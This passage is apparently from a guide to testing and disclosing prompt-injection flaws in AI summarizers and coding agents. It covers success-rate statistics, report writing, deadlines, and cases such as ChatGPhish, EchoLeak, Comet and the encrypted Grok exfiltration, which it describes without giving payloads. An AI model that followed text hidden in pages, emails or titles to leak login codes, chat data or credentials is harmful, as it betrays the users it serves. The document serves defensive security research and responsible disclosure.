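The observed rate is 30%, but another 20 runs might easily give 4 successes or 9. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A method that produces 95% intervals should capture the true rate in 95 of every 100 experiments. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated data to show that the formula most people learn first performs badly on small samples. Even with 100 observations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If all 20 runs fail, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although 20 failures don't prove that success is impossible.

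Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes after comparing methods on small samples. If *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

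For 6 successes in 20 runs, this gives 33.2% plus or minus 18.7 percentage points, or about 15% to 52%. For the clean runs, it gives 0% to 16%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. If something other than the planted text had put the marker into 6 of the 40 outputs, the probability that all 6 would be from planted runs is about 1%. If the marker is a random string, chance is an even less likely explanation, and the clean runs are mainly useful for detecting leftover memory and cached pages.

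The interval applies to one page, one request and one version of the product, and it assumes the runs are independent. Twenty runs on each of five pages aren't equivalent to 100 independent runs, because results from the same page tend to be similar, so the researcher should report each page separately.

### Deciding how many retests are enough

When the vendor says it has fixed the weakness, the researcher restores the saved page with a new marker and repeats the request. An attack that still succeeds at rate *p* will fail in all *n* independent retests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the attack still works at the observed rate of 30%, the chance that it fails every time is 5.8% with 8 retests and 4.0% with 9, so the researcher needs at least 9 to bring that chance below 5%.

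But the true rate may be lower than 30%. If it is 14.5%, the bottom of the interval before rounding, it takes 20 runs for the chance that an unchanged system produces only clean ones to fall below 5%. A researcher who did 20 planted runs in the original test should therefore plan at least 20 for the retest.

| Success rate if the weakness remains | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
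| 14.5% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The lower rows matter because a fix may make an attack rarer without stopping it. If the vendor's change cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 5%, there would still be a 63% chance of seeing no successes in 9 retests.

The 4% figure is the chance of seeing 9 clean runs if nothing has changed. It is easily misread as the chance that nothing has changed given 9 clean runs, which can be much higher. Someone who initially gave the fix a 10% chance of having worked completely and a 90% chance of having changed nothing should still put the chance that nothing has changed at about 27% after those runs.

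Even after many runs, a clean retest can be misleading because the vendor may have blocked only the test page's address or the exact wording of the planted text. The researcher can check for both by using a new address and paraphrasing the text, and can use the harmless invented fact to confirm that text from the page still reaches the model. If the new marker appears even once, and the output isn't merely quoting it, the weakness remains and the researcher can stop testing.

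### When to stop

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, a set of model rules for vendors to adapt, requires researchers to stop once they establish that a vulnerability exists or encounter sensitive data. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for federal agencies says that at either point "you must stop your test, notify us immediately". The live *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of get.gov, a US government website, has the same rule. In July 2026, the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance for suppliers with CISA and cybersecurity bodies in Japan and the Netherlands (NSA, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, the guidance asks suppliers to let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it,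 and to prohibit them from copying data.

A rule to stop at the first proof, read literally, conflicts with a plan for 20 runs. If the marker appears on the third run, the researcher has shown that the planted text can work, but not how often. Some vendors want to know the success rate before they accept a report. The rules exist to prevent harm, and 17 more runs of a harmless test on the researcher's own account add almost none. Finishing a short planned series therefore seems reasonable, although a vendor could disagree. CERT/CC advises researchers to contact the organization when they are unsure whether to proceed.

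Once the code word has appeared in the summary, the researcher knows that hidden text can influence what the assistant writes. Escalating the test by trying the same text on real email or on members of the public would put people at risk to prove something the vendor can examine on its own systems. If the researcher has reason to suspect a data leak, testing for it needs a separate plan that uses one invented record in a test account. Even this may need the vendor's agreement, because CERT/CC's wording forbids exfiltrating "any data under any circumstances" and doesn't explicitly exempt the researcher's own. If a real person's information appears in an output, the test ends with that run, even if the plan called for more.

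## Writing the report and getting it through triage

The researcher has to explain the result to a reviewer who didn't see the test and has many other reports to read. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes how AI tools have strained bug bounty programs by finding bugs faster than people can. Microsoft paid 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from 344 the year before, and Apple has capped the number of bugs one researcher can file. A reviewer with a long queue may close a valid report if the weakness doesn't appear on the first attempt to reproduce it.

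### What the report should contain

Each item in the table answers a question that the reviewer would otherwise have to ask.

| Item | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and settings | Browser, assistant, version or date, account type, memory and connected services | The reviewer tests a different configuration |
| Steps | Every action from opening a new account to seeing the altered summary | The page reaches the model by another route, or not at all |
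| Success rate | Successes, failures, errors and total runs | One failed attempt looks like disproof |
| Clean control | The result on the same page without the planted text | The vendor attributes the result to the model's ordinary behavior |
| Consequence | What happens to a user, and what the user must do first | The reviewer sees a curiosity and no harm |
| Likely cause | The step at which a different design would stop the harm | The vendor closes the report as ordinary prompt injection |
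| Evidence | Complete outputs, server logs and copies of both pages | The vendor can't examine a run it failed to repeat |
| Proposed date | When the researcher intends to publish, and whether the date is open to discussion | The two sides discover late that they expected different dates |
| Test page | A private address for the vendor and a removal date | The vendor has to rebuild the page and may get it wrong |

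A report on the garden-tool test could open like this:

> When a user asks the assistant to summarize a web page, text hidden from visitors can add words to the summary. This happened in 6 of 20 runs with default settings, and in none of 20 runs on the same page without the hidden text. The user sees the added words as part of the assistant's answer. The tests used one page and one request, and did not examine whether hidden text could send data out or trigger an action.

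The last two sentences make the finding look smaller, but a reviewer who discovers the limits alone may wonder what else the report omits.

The reproduction steps should include how the page reached the model. A browser's summarize command and an address pasted into a chat can give the model different text, so a reviewer who uses the wrong one may see nothing unusual. The attack may also fail by chance, so if it works 30% of the time, the report should suggest at least nine attempts, each in a new conversation.

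The researcher may have taken the test page down by this point. Restoring it at a new, unguessable address that only the vendor receives keeps the public away and makes it easier to identify the vendor's visits in the server log. If the vendor can't reproduce the result and the log shows no visit, the reviewer probably never loaded the page. The planted text belongs in a clearly labeled attachment, since the vendor may use a language model to sort incoming reports.

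When the report gives the likely cause, it should name the specific decisions in the software around the model that exposed the data, not just "prompt injection". Elad Meged of Novee Security found weaknesses in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". In his view, the vulnerabilities were in the surrounding software, which approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default.

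### Describing the harm accurately

A researcher who wants a bounty or publicity has a reason to describe the worst thing an attacker might do. But if the evidence doesn't support the first claim a reviewer checks, the reviewer will trust the other claims less.

| What the test showed | What the researcher can claim | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| A code word appeared in the summary | A page can add words to its own summary | That the page's author controls the assistant |
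| A false alert appeared with a working link | Users may mistake an outsider's link for the vendor's | That they will click it or lose an account |
| The tester's server received an image request from the user's browser | Displaying the summary reveals the user's IP address and browser details | That the page can obtain the conversation |
| The tester's server received an invented record | A page can make the assistant send out that kind of data | That the page can obtain everything in the account |

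The tester should check whose IP address the log shows for the image request. If the vendor's server fetched the image, the log will show the vendor's address, and the user's stays private.

The harm can also depend on what the user has connected to the assistant. In October 2025 the security company ERNW found that planted text in a web page's title could make Microsoft's Copilot, running in a Firefox sidebar, find a login code in the user's email and send it to an outside server. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, a post on ERNW's blog Insinuator, reports that the free version of Copilot could retrieve only an email's subject, sender and time. ERNW stated the impact precisely by explaining that this was still serious because some websites put login codes in the subject line. The post's heading is less precise. It refers to "Stealing Emails", but the test obtained a code from a subject line, not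 the body of a message.

A researcher can start with a modest demonstration and prove more later. The security researcher Aonan Guan first showed Anthropic that its code-review tool would run a harmless command planted in the title of a proposed code change. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic then asked whether Guan could obtain access credentials the same way, and he showed that he could. A researcher who waits for such a request can agree with the vendor on the limits of the stronger test before running it.

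### Permiso's report to OpenAI

In 2026 the security company Permiso published a timeline of its dealings with OpenAI over a weakness it named ChatGPhish. Its researcher Andi Ahmeti had added instructions to web pages, opened them in Firefox and used the browser's command to have ChatGPT summarize them. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary and then added a false notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a clickable link to an outside site. In other versions, ChatGPT displayed a QR code or loaded an image from an outside server that recorded the user's IP address, browser details and the time of the request. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes tests on a GitHub page and then on a self-hosted page, the second of which ruled out a cause specific to GitHub.

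Permiso filed its first report, "Untrusted Markdown Rendering Leads to XSS, Phishing, and Data Exfiltration", on April 29 through Bugcrowd, a bounty platform that OpenAI uses. (Markdown is the set of formatting codes that ChatGPT turns into links and pictures.) On April 30 OpenAI marked the report Not Reproducible, saying it lacked detail. Permiso filed a revised report on May 1 with fuller steps, screenshots and clearer demonstrations. OpenAI first classified it as Not Applicable and later marked it as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked to discuss the wider impact on May 7 and published its findings on May 29.

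A better first report might have avoided the first rejection. Permiso hasn't published either report, but the titles suggest two possible problems. The first title mentioned XSS, or cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs inside a trusted website. Permiso's public account shows links and images but no running code, so a reviewer who looked for XSS may have found nothing. The first title also didn't mention the summarize command. If the report's steps didn't either, the reviewer may have given ChatGPT the page in some other way. Permiso dropped XSS from the second title and added "Summarize Page".

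"Data exfiltration" was also a strong term for what the image request revealed. Anyone who runs a web page already receives each visitor's IP address and browser details when the page loads. The leak matters more when the attacker plants the text on someone else's site, such as GitHub, or wants to know that a particular person asked for a summary. Permiso's public account doesn't include a success rate or a result for a page without the planted text. Both would have helped a reviewer who saw the attack fail, particularly since OpenAI's newer bounty requires a success rate of at least 50%.

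A better report from Permiso would not have changed the outcome on May 1. If OpenAI already had a report, even a perfect one from Permiso would have been a duplicate. Better steps also could not have settled whether OpenAI considered the behavior a vulnerability, because that was a question of scope. The weak first report did use up about two of the 30 days before publication.

Permiso describes its May 7 message as a request to clarify the broader impact. *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Хакер, adds that Ahmeti tried to clarify how his finding differed from the existing ticket and received no answer. Narrow questions are easiest for a vendor to answer, so a researcher in this position can ask whether the earlier ticket covers images as well as links, whether it covers the same summarize command, and when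 the vendor expects a fix.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own account or announced a fix. Expert Insights said in *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) that it had asked the company for comment, and the article still carried no reply on June 25. In *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), eWeek inferred from Permiso's timeline that OpenAI hadn't fixed the weakness by May 31. That is plausible, but Permiso's timeline alone can't show what OpenAI was doing under the earlier ticket. Someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether the weakness is still there.

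Vendors sometimes reverse a rejection. GitHub told Guan that a weakness in its Copilot coding agent was a known issue it couldn't reproduce. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* quotes GitHub calling it a "previously identified architectural limitation". GitHub later reopened the report and paid him $500.

### When several companies are involved

Permiso and ERNW both used a summary feature in Firefox, but Permiso reported its finding to OpenAI and ERNW reported to Mozilla, which makes the browser. Both choices made sense because they had attacked different steps, and each reported to the company that could fix the step it had attacked.

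When a user asks Firefox to summarize a page, the browser writes a prompt and sends it to another company's chatbot in the sidebar. The prompt contains the page's title, part of its text and an instruction to summarize. ERNW planted its text in the title because Firefox included the whole title, while an attacker couldn't reliably control which part of the page Firefox would select. The chatbot received everything as if the user had typed it. ERNW argues that chatbot makers probably check outside documents closely but trust the user's words, so Firefox bypassed those checks by mixing a stranger's text into the user's message. Mozilla wrote the prompt and could change it.

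Permiso says that Firefox only passes the page along and that the fault is in how ChatGPT displays the answer. If ChatGPT stopped loading outside images, the tracking would end whichever browser supplied the page, so Permiso had good reason to report the weakness to OpenAI. But Permiso's description suggests that it used the feature ERNW examined. If so, ERNW's argument applies here too. Firefox would have presented the page's text to ChatGPT as part of a user's message, and Permiso should have told Mozilla too. Permiso's timeline doesn't mention a report to Mozilla.

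To find out who is responsible, a researcher can change one component at a time and repeat the test.

| Result | Who should get the first report |
|---|---|
| The attack works in one browser with several assistants | The browser's maker |
| The attack works in one assistant through several browsers | The assistant's maker |
| The attack works when sent directly to the model, and in other products built on it | The model's developer and the vendor of the product tested |
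| The attack works with only one combination | Both companies |

Each combination needs several runs. Neither Permiso's nor ERNW's public account includes the full comparison. Permiso changed the page but kept Firefox and ChatGPT, and ERNW demonstrated its attack only with Copilot. The comparison is only a guide, because a company that didn't cause the weakness may still be able to stop the harm faster.

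If two companies need to know, the researcher should tell each that the other has a report and propose the same publication date to both. Some vendors, including Anthropic, restrict this, so the researcher may have to ask for permission in the first message.

Reporting to one company can be enough to involve another. Mozilla acknowledged ERNW's report and deadline on October 21, 2025, a day after receiving the report, and contacted Microsoft during the months of discussion that followed. At some point Mozilla limited the length of the page title in the prompt, but didn't mention the change in the bug tracker it was using to discuss the problem with ERNW. Firefox still puts outside text into the user's message, but according to Insinuator, a successful attack is very unlikely with the limit in place. ERNW couldn't reproduce the original attack before publishing on June 16, 2026, because an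 unrelated bug had stopped the summary feature from working with Copilot.

### Bringing in a coordinator

A coordinator such as CERT/CC is useful when a vendor doesn't answer, when companies disagree about who should fix a weakness, or when the weakness affects too many products for one person to handle. CERT/CC generally prefers that researchers try the vendor first. If it takes the case, it can bring the researcher and the affected companies into one private discussion on its VINCE platform. It may decline the case, and it can't order anyone to fix a product. It is also the wrong place to dispute the size of a bounty.

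Permiso could reasonably have contacted CERT/CC in mid-May, after a week without an answer to its last message. A coordinator might have found out whether the earlier ticket covered the same weakness, and could have brought Mozilla into the discussion. ERNW needed a coordinator less because Mozilla was already talking to Microsoft.

The coordinator needs the original report, the vendor's replies, the dates of every contact and the proposed publication date. Researchers outside the United States may be better off contacting their national cybersecurity authority, especially where the law requires them to notify it anyway, as in Belgium.

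### Severity scores and CVEs

Vendors commonly rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do anything. A score of 9 or more is critical. The researcher can suggest a score, but the vendor usually decides the official score. None of the questions covers the success rate, so a payload that works once in ten runs can score the same as one that always works. The report should therefore give the rate separately. A high score doesn't guarantee a large reward. Anthropic raised its rating of Guan's first finding from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100.

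Organizations called CVE numbering authorities assign CVEs. They include Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which cover their own products, and GitHub, which serves open-source projects on its site. A researcher normally asks the vendor for a CVE first and can appeal a refusal within the CVE program.

A CVE is most useful when customers have to do something. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reports that Claude Code's list of safe commands was too broad. An attacker who got planted text into the model's context window could make the tool read a file and send its contents out without the user's confirmation. The entry identifies versions before 1.0.24 as outdated, so customers can check whether their copy is affected. It also treats the overbroad list as the flaw and the planted text as the way to exploit it.

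Hosted services such as ChatGPT on the web often get no CVE because users can't choose a version and have nothing to install. The Hacker News covered Permiso's finding alongside several others. It listed fixed versions for Apple's operating systems and for BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in agent. It also listed two CVEs for Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications, but it gave no fixed version or CVE for ChatGPT. The CVE program allows identifiers for hosted services, and Microsoft assigned one in 2025 to EchoLeak, a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, although customers had nothing to install. Even without a patch to install, customers can use a public record to learn when they were exposed and check their own logs for signs of an attack. Researchers can ask in the first report whether the vendor plans to publish one.

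### The dispute over Guan's reports

In April 2026 Guan publicly complained about vendors that pay for reports and then tell users nothing. He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University had planted instructions in text that outsiders can post on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the three affected products, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In his own post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan writes that Google's agent published its access key where anyone could read it, and that he bypassed three extra layers of protection in GitHub's agent. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337.

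None of the three had assigned a CVE or published an advisory when Lyons asked them about it, and none replied to her. Guan argued that users needed a warning because some had pinned their automated workflows to a vulnerable version, which the workflows keep running until someone changes the setting. He said those users "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack".

Anthropic did add a warning to its documentation that the review tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should examine only trusted code changes. The company could therefore argue that the attack involved a use it doesn't support and no patch could make safe. But people rarely reread the instructions for a tool that already works. An advisory could have given existing users the documentation's advice to require a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on an outsider's changes. Guan's argument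 is weaker for GitHub's agent because GitHub runs it on its own infrastructure and can update it for everyone.

Google published an advisory, called "Update to the Trust Model", for a weakness that Meged had reported in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. The weakness received the maximum severity score of 10.0. So a vendor can warn users about a flaw in its own software even when attackers reach it through prompt injection. Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic had treated him well and was right to pay for each of his findings, but he objected that separate payments make each case look closed while the underlying exposure remains.

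Guan's second dispute with Anthropic, in May, concerned a way he had found around Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to stop the tool from contacting unapproved servers. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* dates the flaw from October 20, 2025. Anthropic fixed it in its public code on March 27, 2026, and released the fix on March 31. Guan reported the flaw on April 3. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*, Anthropic said its own team had already found and fixed it, and marked his report as a duplicate.

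The dates support Anthropic on who was first, since the fix was public a week before the report arrived. They don't resolve Guan's other complaint, reported by Lyons (2026) in *Even Claude agrees*, that this was the second time in five months that Anthropic had fixed a sandbox bypass without a CVE or advisory specific to Claude Code. The earlier bypass had an identifier, CVE-2025-66479, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, but Guan wanted one for Claude Code, the product that people had installed. Besides installing the update, anyone who relied on the sandbox during those five months might need to check their logs and replace passwords or access keys.

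## Setting the deadline, checking the fix and deciding when to publish

The publication date in the first report is only a proposal, and vendors often ask for more time. A researcher who decides in advance what would justify a delay can treat friendly and unhelpful vendors alike. Several organizations publish their deadlines, and an independent researcher can adopt one and link to it in the report.

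### Published deadlines

CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it is reported, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule in October 2000, and its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* still contained it in June 2026. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organization to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help.

Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, allows twice as long. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor does, the team waits 30 more days so that users can install it; otherwise, the team publishes on day 90. The extra 30 days date from 2021. The policy's goals are faster patches, more thorough patches and better adoption by users (Willis, 2021).

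The AI security companies HiddenLayer and Mindgard have their own disclosure rules. The HiddenLayer terms below are as of November 2025, and the Mindgard terms come from its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers weaknesses that OpenAI finds in other companies' software.

| Policy | Time to publication | Reasons for more time | If the vendor doesn't answer | Under active exploitation |
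|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Changes to standards or to core parts of an operating system | 45 days | Probably sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | Up to 14 days, if the vendor commits to a fix in that time | 90 days | 7 days, or 30 days after a timely fix |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days in one passage, 90 in another | 30 days, for example when a patch is nearly ready | 45 days, after 15 without an acknowledgment | Possibly sooner |
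| Mindgard | 90 days in one passage, 30 in another | Usually up to 30 days, renewable if work progresses | Goes ahead after at least three attempts over 30 days or more | Possibly limited advice to users before day 30 |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | No deadline to extend | May publish | May publish |

HiddenLayer and Mindgard each give two different deadlines, and a vendor could reasonably rely on the longer one. A report should therefore give a calendar date as well as a link to a policy.

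The policies also differ on when the count begins. Project Zero counts from the day it notifies the vendor. CERT/CC's public policy sets the start at the initial report, but CERT/CC tells vendors that it counts from its first attempt to contact them, which may be somewhat later. HiddenLayer's 60 days run from the day it discovers or hears of the weakness, so any time its staff spend writing the report leaves the vendor less time to respond. The fairest starting point is the first report the vendor could act on. If a reviewer can't reproduce the result because the researcher left out a step, the count should restart with the corrected report.

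Project Zero rarely grants extensions, and Google Project Zero (2019), an FAQ the team last updated in July 2025, lists 10 cases out of 2,103. The longest case lasted 216 days and concerned Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design. Mindgard makes allowance for weaknesses in AI products that require retraining a model, provided the vendor protects users in the meantime, for instance with a filter. In a good request for more time, the vendor names the change it is making and the date it expects to finish. Saying only that prompt injection is difficult isn't enough, because that is true of every report in this field and would justify an endless delay.

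Evidence of real attacks is a reason to publish sooner, because attackers already know about the weakness and secrecy mainly keeps users from learning about it. This evidence is hard to get for planted content. A public page with hidden instructions shows that somebody tried an attack, but not that it worked. Usually only the vendor has logs that could show whether it did, so the researcher should include a request to check them in the first report.

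In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero discloses, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, that it has made the report. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline. The trial is meant to help companies that build on the affected software and would otherwise learn of a fix late. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. Attackers would learn little from such a notice about a summarizer, because they already assume that these products are open to injection. They would learn much more if the notice added that the weakness involved page titles or remote images.

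The other change concerns vendors that refuse to act. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, gives vendors 120 days with no extensions, or 7 days if the weakness is being actively exploited. By April 2026, VulnCheck also warned in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* that this timetable may no longer apply if a vendor doesn't intend to fix the weakness or issue an advisory. The warning isn't in a December 2025 copy, so VulnCheck seems to have added it between those dates.

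### The economic case for a deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu set out the standard economic argument in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a planner acting for the public decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays the full cost of developing the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so, left alone, it usually takes longer than would be best for everyone. A shorter period of secrecy pushes the vendor to work faster, but if the period ends before the patch is released, attackers learn about the vulnerability while users are still unprotected.

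A simplified version of this trade-off shows what it depends on. Suppose users suffer harm *a* per day while the weakness is secret and *b* per day when it is public and unfixed. Without a deadline, the vendor takes *T* days, and the total harm is *aT*. With a deadline of *D* days, the vendor meets it with probability *q* and otherwise needs *m* more days. The expected harm is then at most *aD* + (1 − *q*)*bm*, and the deadline is certain to help if

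*a*(*T* − *D*) > (1 − *q*)*bm*

Project Zero's experience gives rough values for ordinary software. Before its researchers used deadlines, many fixes took over six months, so *T* is about 180. Vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline in time. The team says a patch usually arrives shortly after a missed deadline, which might mean two weeks. With these values, the deadline helps unless a day of public exposure is more than about 140 times as harmful as a day of secret exposure.

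The evidence that deadlines cause faster fixes is weaker than the 95.5% figure makes it look. Project Zero found that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But the team is judging its own policy, and it has no comparison group of similar reports without deadlines. It also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those from people who set no deadline, so some of the time saved on its reports may have come from delaying others.

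More recent figures are less favorable. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page for 2026, updated on November 3, listed 57 reports that vendors had closed, 54 of them within 90 days. The median was 42 days. Another six had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed weakness hardly helps attackers in the short term. Its reports typically describe one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. The team makes an exception for weaknesses that take little extra work to exploit, such as design flaws and logic errors, because attackers do wait for those to be published. Planted content falls under this exception because a working payload may be a paragraph of ordinary English.

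### Brave's report on Comet

Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and its assistant can both read pages and act on them. Brave found a weakness in Comet while comparing other products with Brave's own assistant. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a demonstration in which they hid text behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet looked up the user's email address, read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail account and posted both as a reply to the comment. Whoever wrote the comment could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

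Brave discovered and reported the weakness on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged the report on July 27 and made its first fix the same day. On July 28 Brave repeated the test, found the fix incomplete and sent Perplexity more details. On August 11 Brave gave one week's notice of publication. The weakness appeared to be fixed in Brave's final test on August 13, and Brave published on August 20. After further testing, Brave updated the post to say that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack and that Brave had reported it again.

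PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes a different account from Perplexity's head of communications, whose statement began "This vulnerability is fixed" and credited Brave with helping to identify and repair it. Both companies may be right if Perplexity meant the demonstration in the report and Brave meant the wider kind of attack. That distinction did little to help Comet users decide whether to summarize a stranger's page. Two months later, Brave found that planted text in screenshots could also reach the assistant. Willison (2025) observed that Brave's post about its October findings didn't make clear whether the affected vendors had fixed the vulnerabilities.

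Brave took the right steps in the right order, but published believing that a fix worked when it didn't. Its timeline gives no number of runs for August 13, doesn't mention changing the wording, and lists no test in the week before publication. The product could have changed in that week, and new runs with paraphrased text might have shown that the fix was incomplete. Brave could then have given Perplexity more time, because only 26 days had passed since its report.

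Brave sells a competing browser, so it had a commercial reason to publish a rival's weakness quickly. It also had a good public-interest reason, because other companies were about to release similar products. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Sahib helped make those recommendations, so the claim is not independent, but a private report to Perplexity could not have had the benefit it describes.

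### EchoLeak and the Grok report

Microsoft needed much longer to fix EchoLeak, the data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email with planted text could make Copilot leak internal information through the address of an image, without the user clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defenses that the attack had to get past: a classifier for catching injections, a filter that removed outside links and a list of approved image domains. Microsoft could have stopped the attack at any of the three, but had to find out which changes would reliably block it.

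Aim reported the weakness in January 2025. Its cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft tried a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a case. He explained that the weakness was new and that it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and teach them about it. Aim waited to publish until the fix was complete. Microsoft completed it on its own servers in May, and Aim published on June 11. Microsoft thanked Aim and said that customers were unaffected and didn't need to do anything.

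The CVE's timing shows how Microsoft and Aim coordinated. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft reserved the number on April 9 and published the entry on the day Aim published its research. The record on GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* page has a dash in place of the affected version because customers can't choose which version they use.

Adversa AI, another security company, had almost no contact with the vendor it reported to. Its *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page that made xAI's assistant Grok send out a user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts when the user asked for a summary. The planted instructions were encrypted, so a filter that only read the page could not recognize them. Grok decrypted them by running code and followed them.

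Adversa reported this to xAI on June 3, 2026, directly and through xAI's bounty program. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable. Adversa wrote again on August 4 and August 10 and received no answer. On August 19 it confirmed that the attack still worked, and it published the next day without the payload. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts since June, and that failures came from decryption errors. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* also reports that Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (2026) repeats Adversa's account of xAI's silence, so it does not independently confirm that account.

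In the table, days count from the first report.

| | Comet | EchoLeak | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | July 25, 2025 | January 2025 | June 3, 2026 |
| Acknowledgment | Day 2 | Date not public | Date not public |
| First attempt at a fix | Day 2 | April 2025 | None announced |
| Discovery that it was incomplete | Day 3 | May 2025 | Not applicable |
| Later fix | Day 19, also incomplete | May 2025, between days 90 and 150 | None announced |
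| Publication | Day 26 | June 11, 2025, between days 131 and 161 | Day 78 |
| Finder's view at publication | Apparently fixed | Fixed | Still working the day before |
| Vendor's account | Fixed, with Brave's help | Fixed, customers unaffected | No reply to Adversa's follow-ups |

Under either published deadline, Aim would have disclosed EchoLeak before Microsoft finished fixing it. CERT/CC's normal 45 days would have ended in February or March 2025, before Microsoft's first attempt at a fix. Project Zero's 90 days would have ended between April 1 and May 1, while Microsoft was still working. Aim's patience probably prevented harm, since Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that attackers ever used the weakness. But waiting was also a risk, because Aim could not know in advance whether attackers would find it. If they had found it in February, companies would have kept using Copilot for months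 without a warning.

Adversa published after 78 days, 12 days before a 90-day deadline would have expired, but xAI had given it no reason to wait. Adversa mentions no follow-up until day 62 and no attempt to involve a coordinator. The same technique had made Google's Gemini produce forbidden content, but Adversa didn't report this to Google because jailbreaks are outside Google's disclosure program. A report that earns no bounty can still give a company time to prepare, and a short email to Google would have taken little effort.

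### Deadlines for weaknesses that come back

The economic argument assumes that the vendor can produce a patch and users can install it. With a hosted summarizer, users have nothing to install, because the vendor updates the service for everyone. Project Zero's extra 30 days would therefore have no purpose if the whole fix were on the vendor's servers. Comet is a browser that people install, so a fix in the browser would still need time to reach them.

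Instant updates don't guarantee quick fixes. Mozilla took 19 days to fix Tabstack, and Microsoft took at least three months to fix EchoLeak. Most of that time went into understanding the weakness and finding a change that worked, and a deadline can speed up that work only if the vendor wasn't already trying. In the Comet case, the apparent fix came two days after Brave announced its publication date. The notice may have prompted it, but Perplexity may have been about to release the change anyway.

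A vendor may close one route while planted text still gets through another. Microsoft has published further CVEs for leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot since EchoLeak. In *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft tells customers that it has already dealt with the weakness and published the entry for transparency. The second describes a command injection that lets an outsider obtain information over a network, which is very close to the description of EchoLeak. The entries are too brief to show whether the attacks had the same cause, but they show that one successful fix didn't end such leaks.

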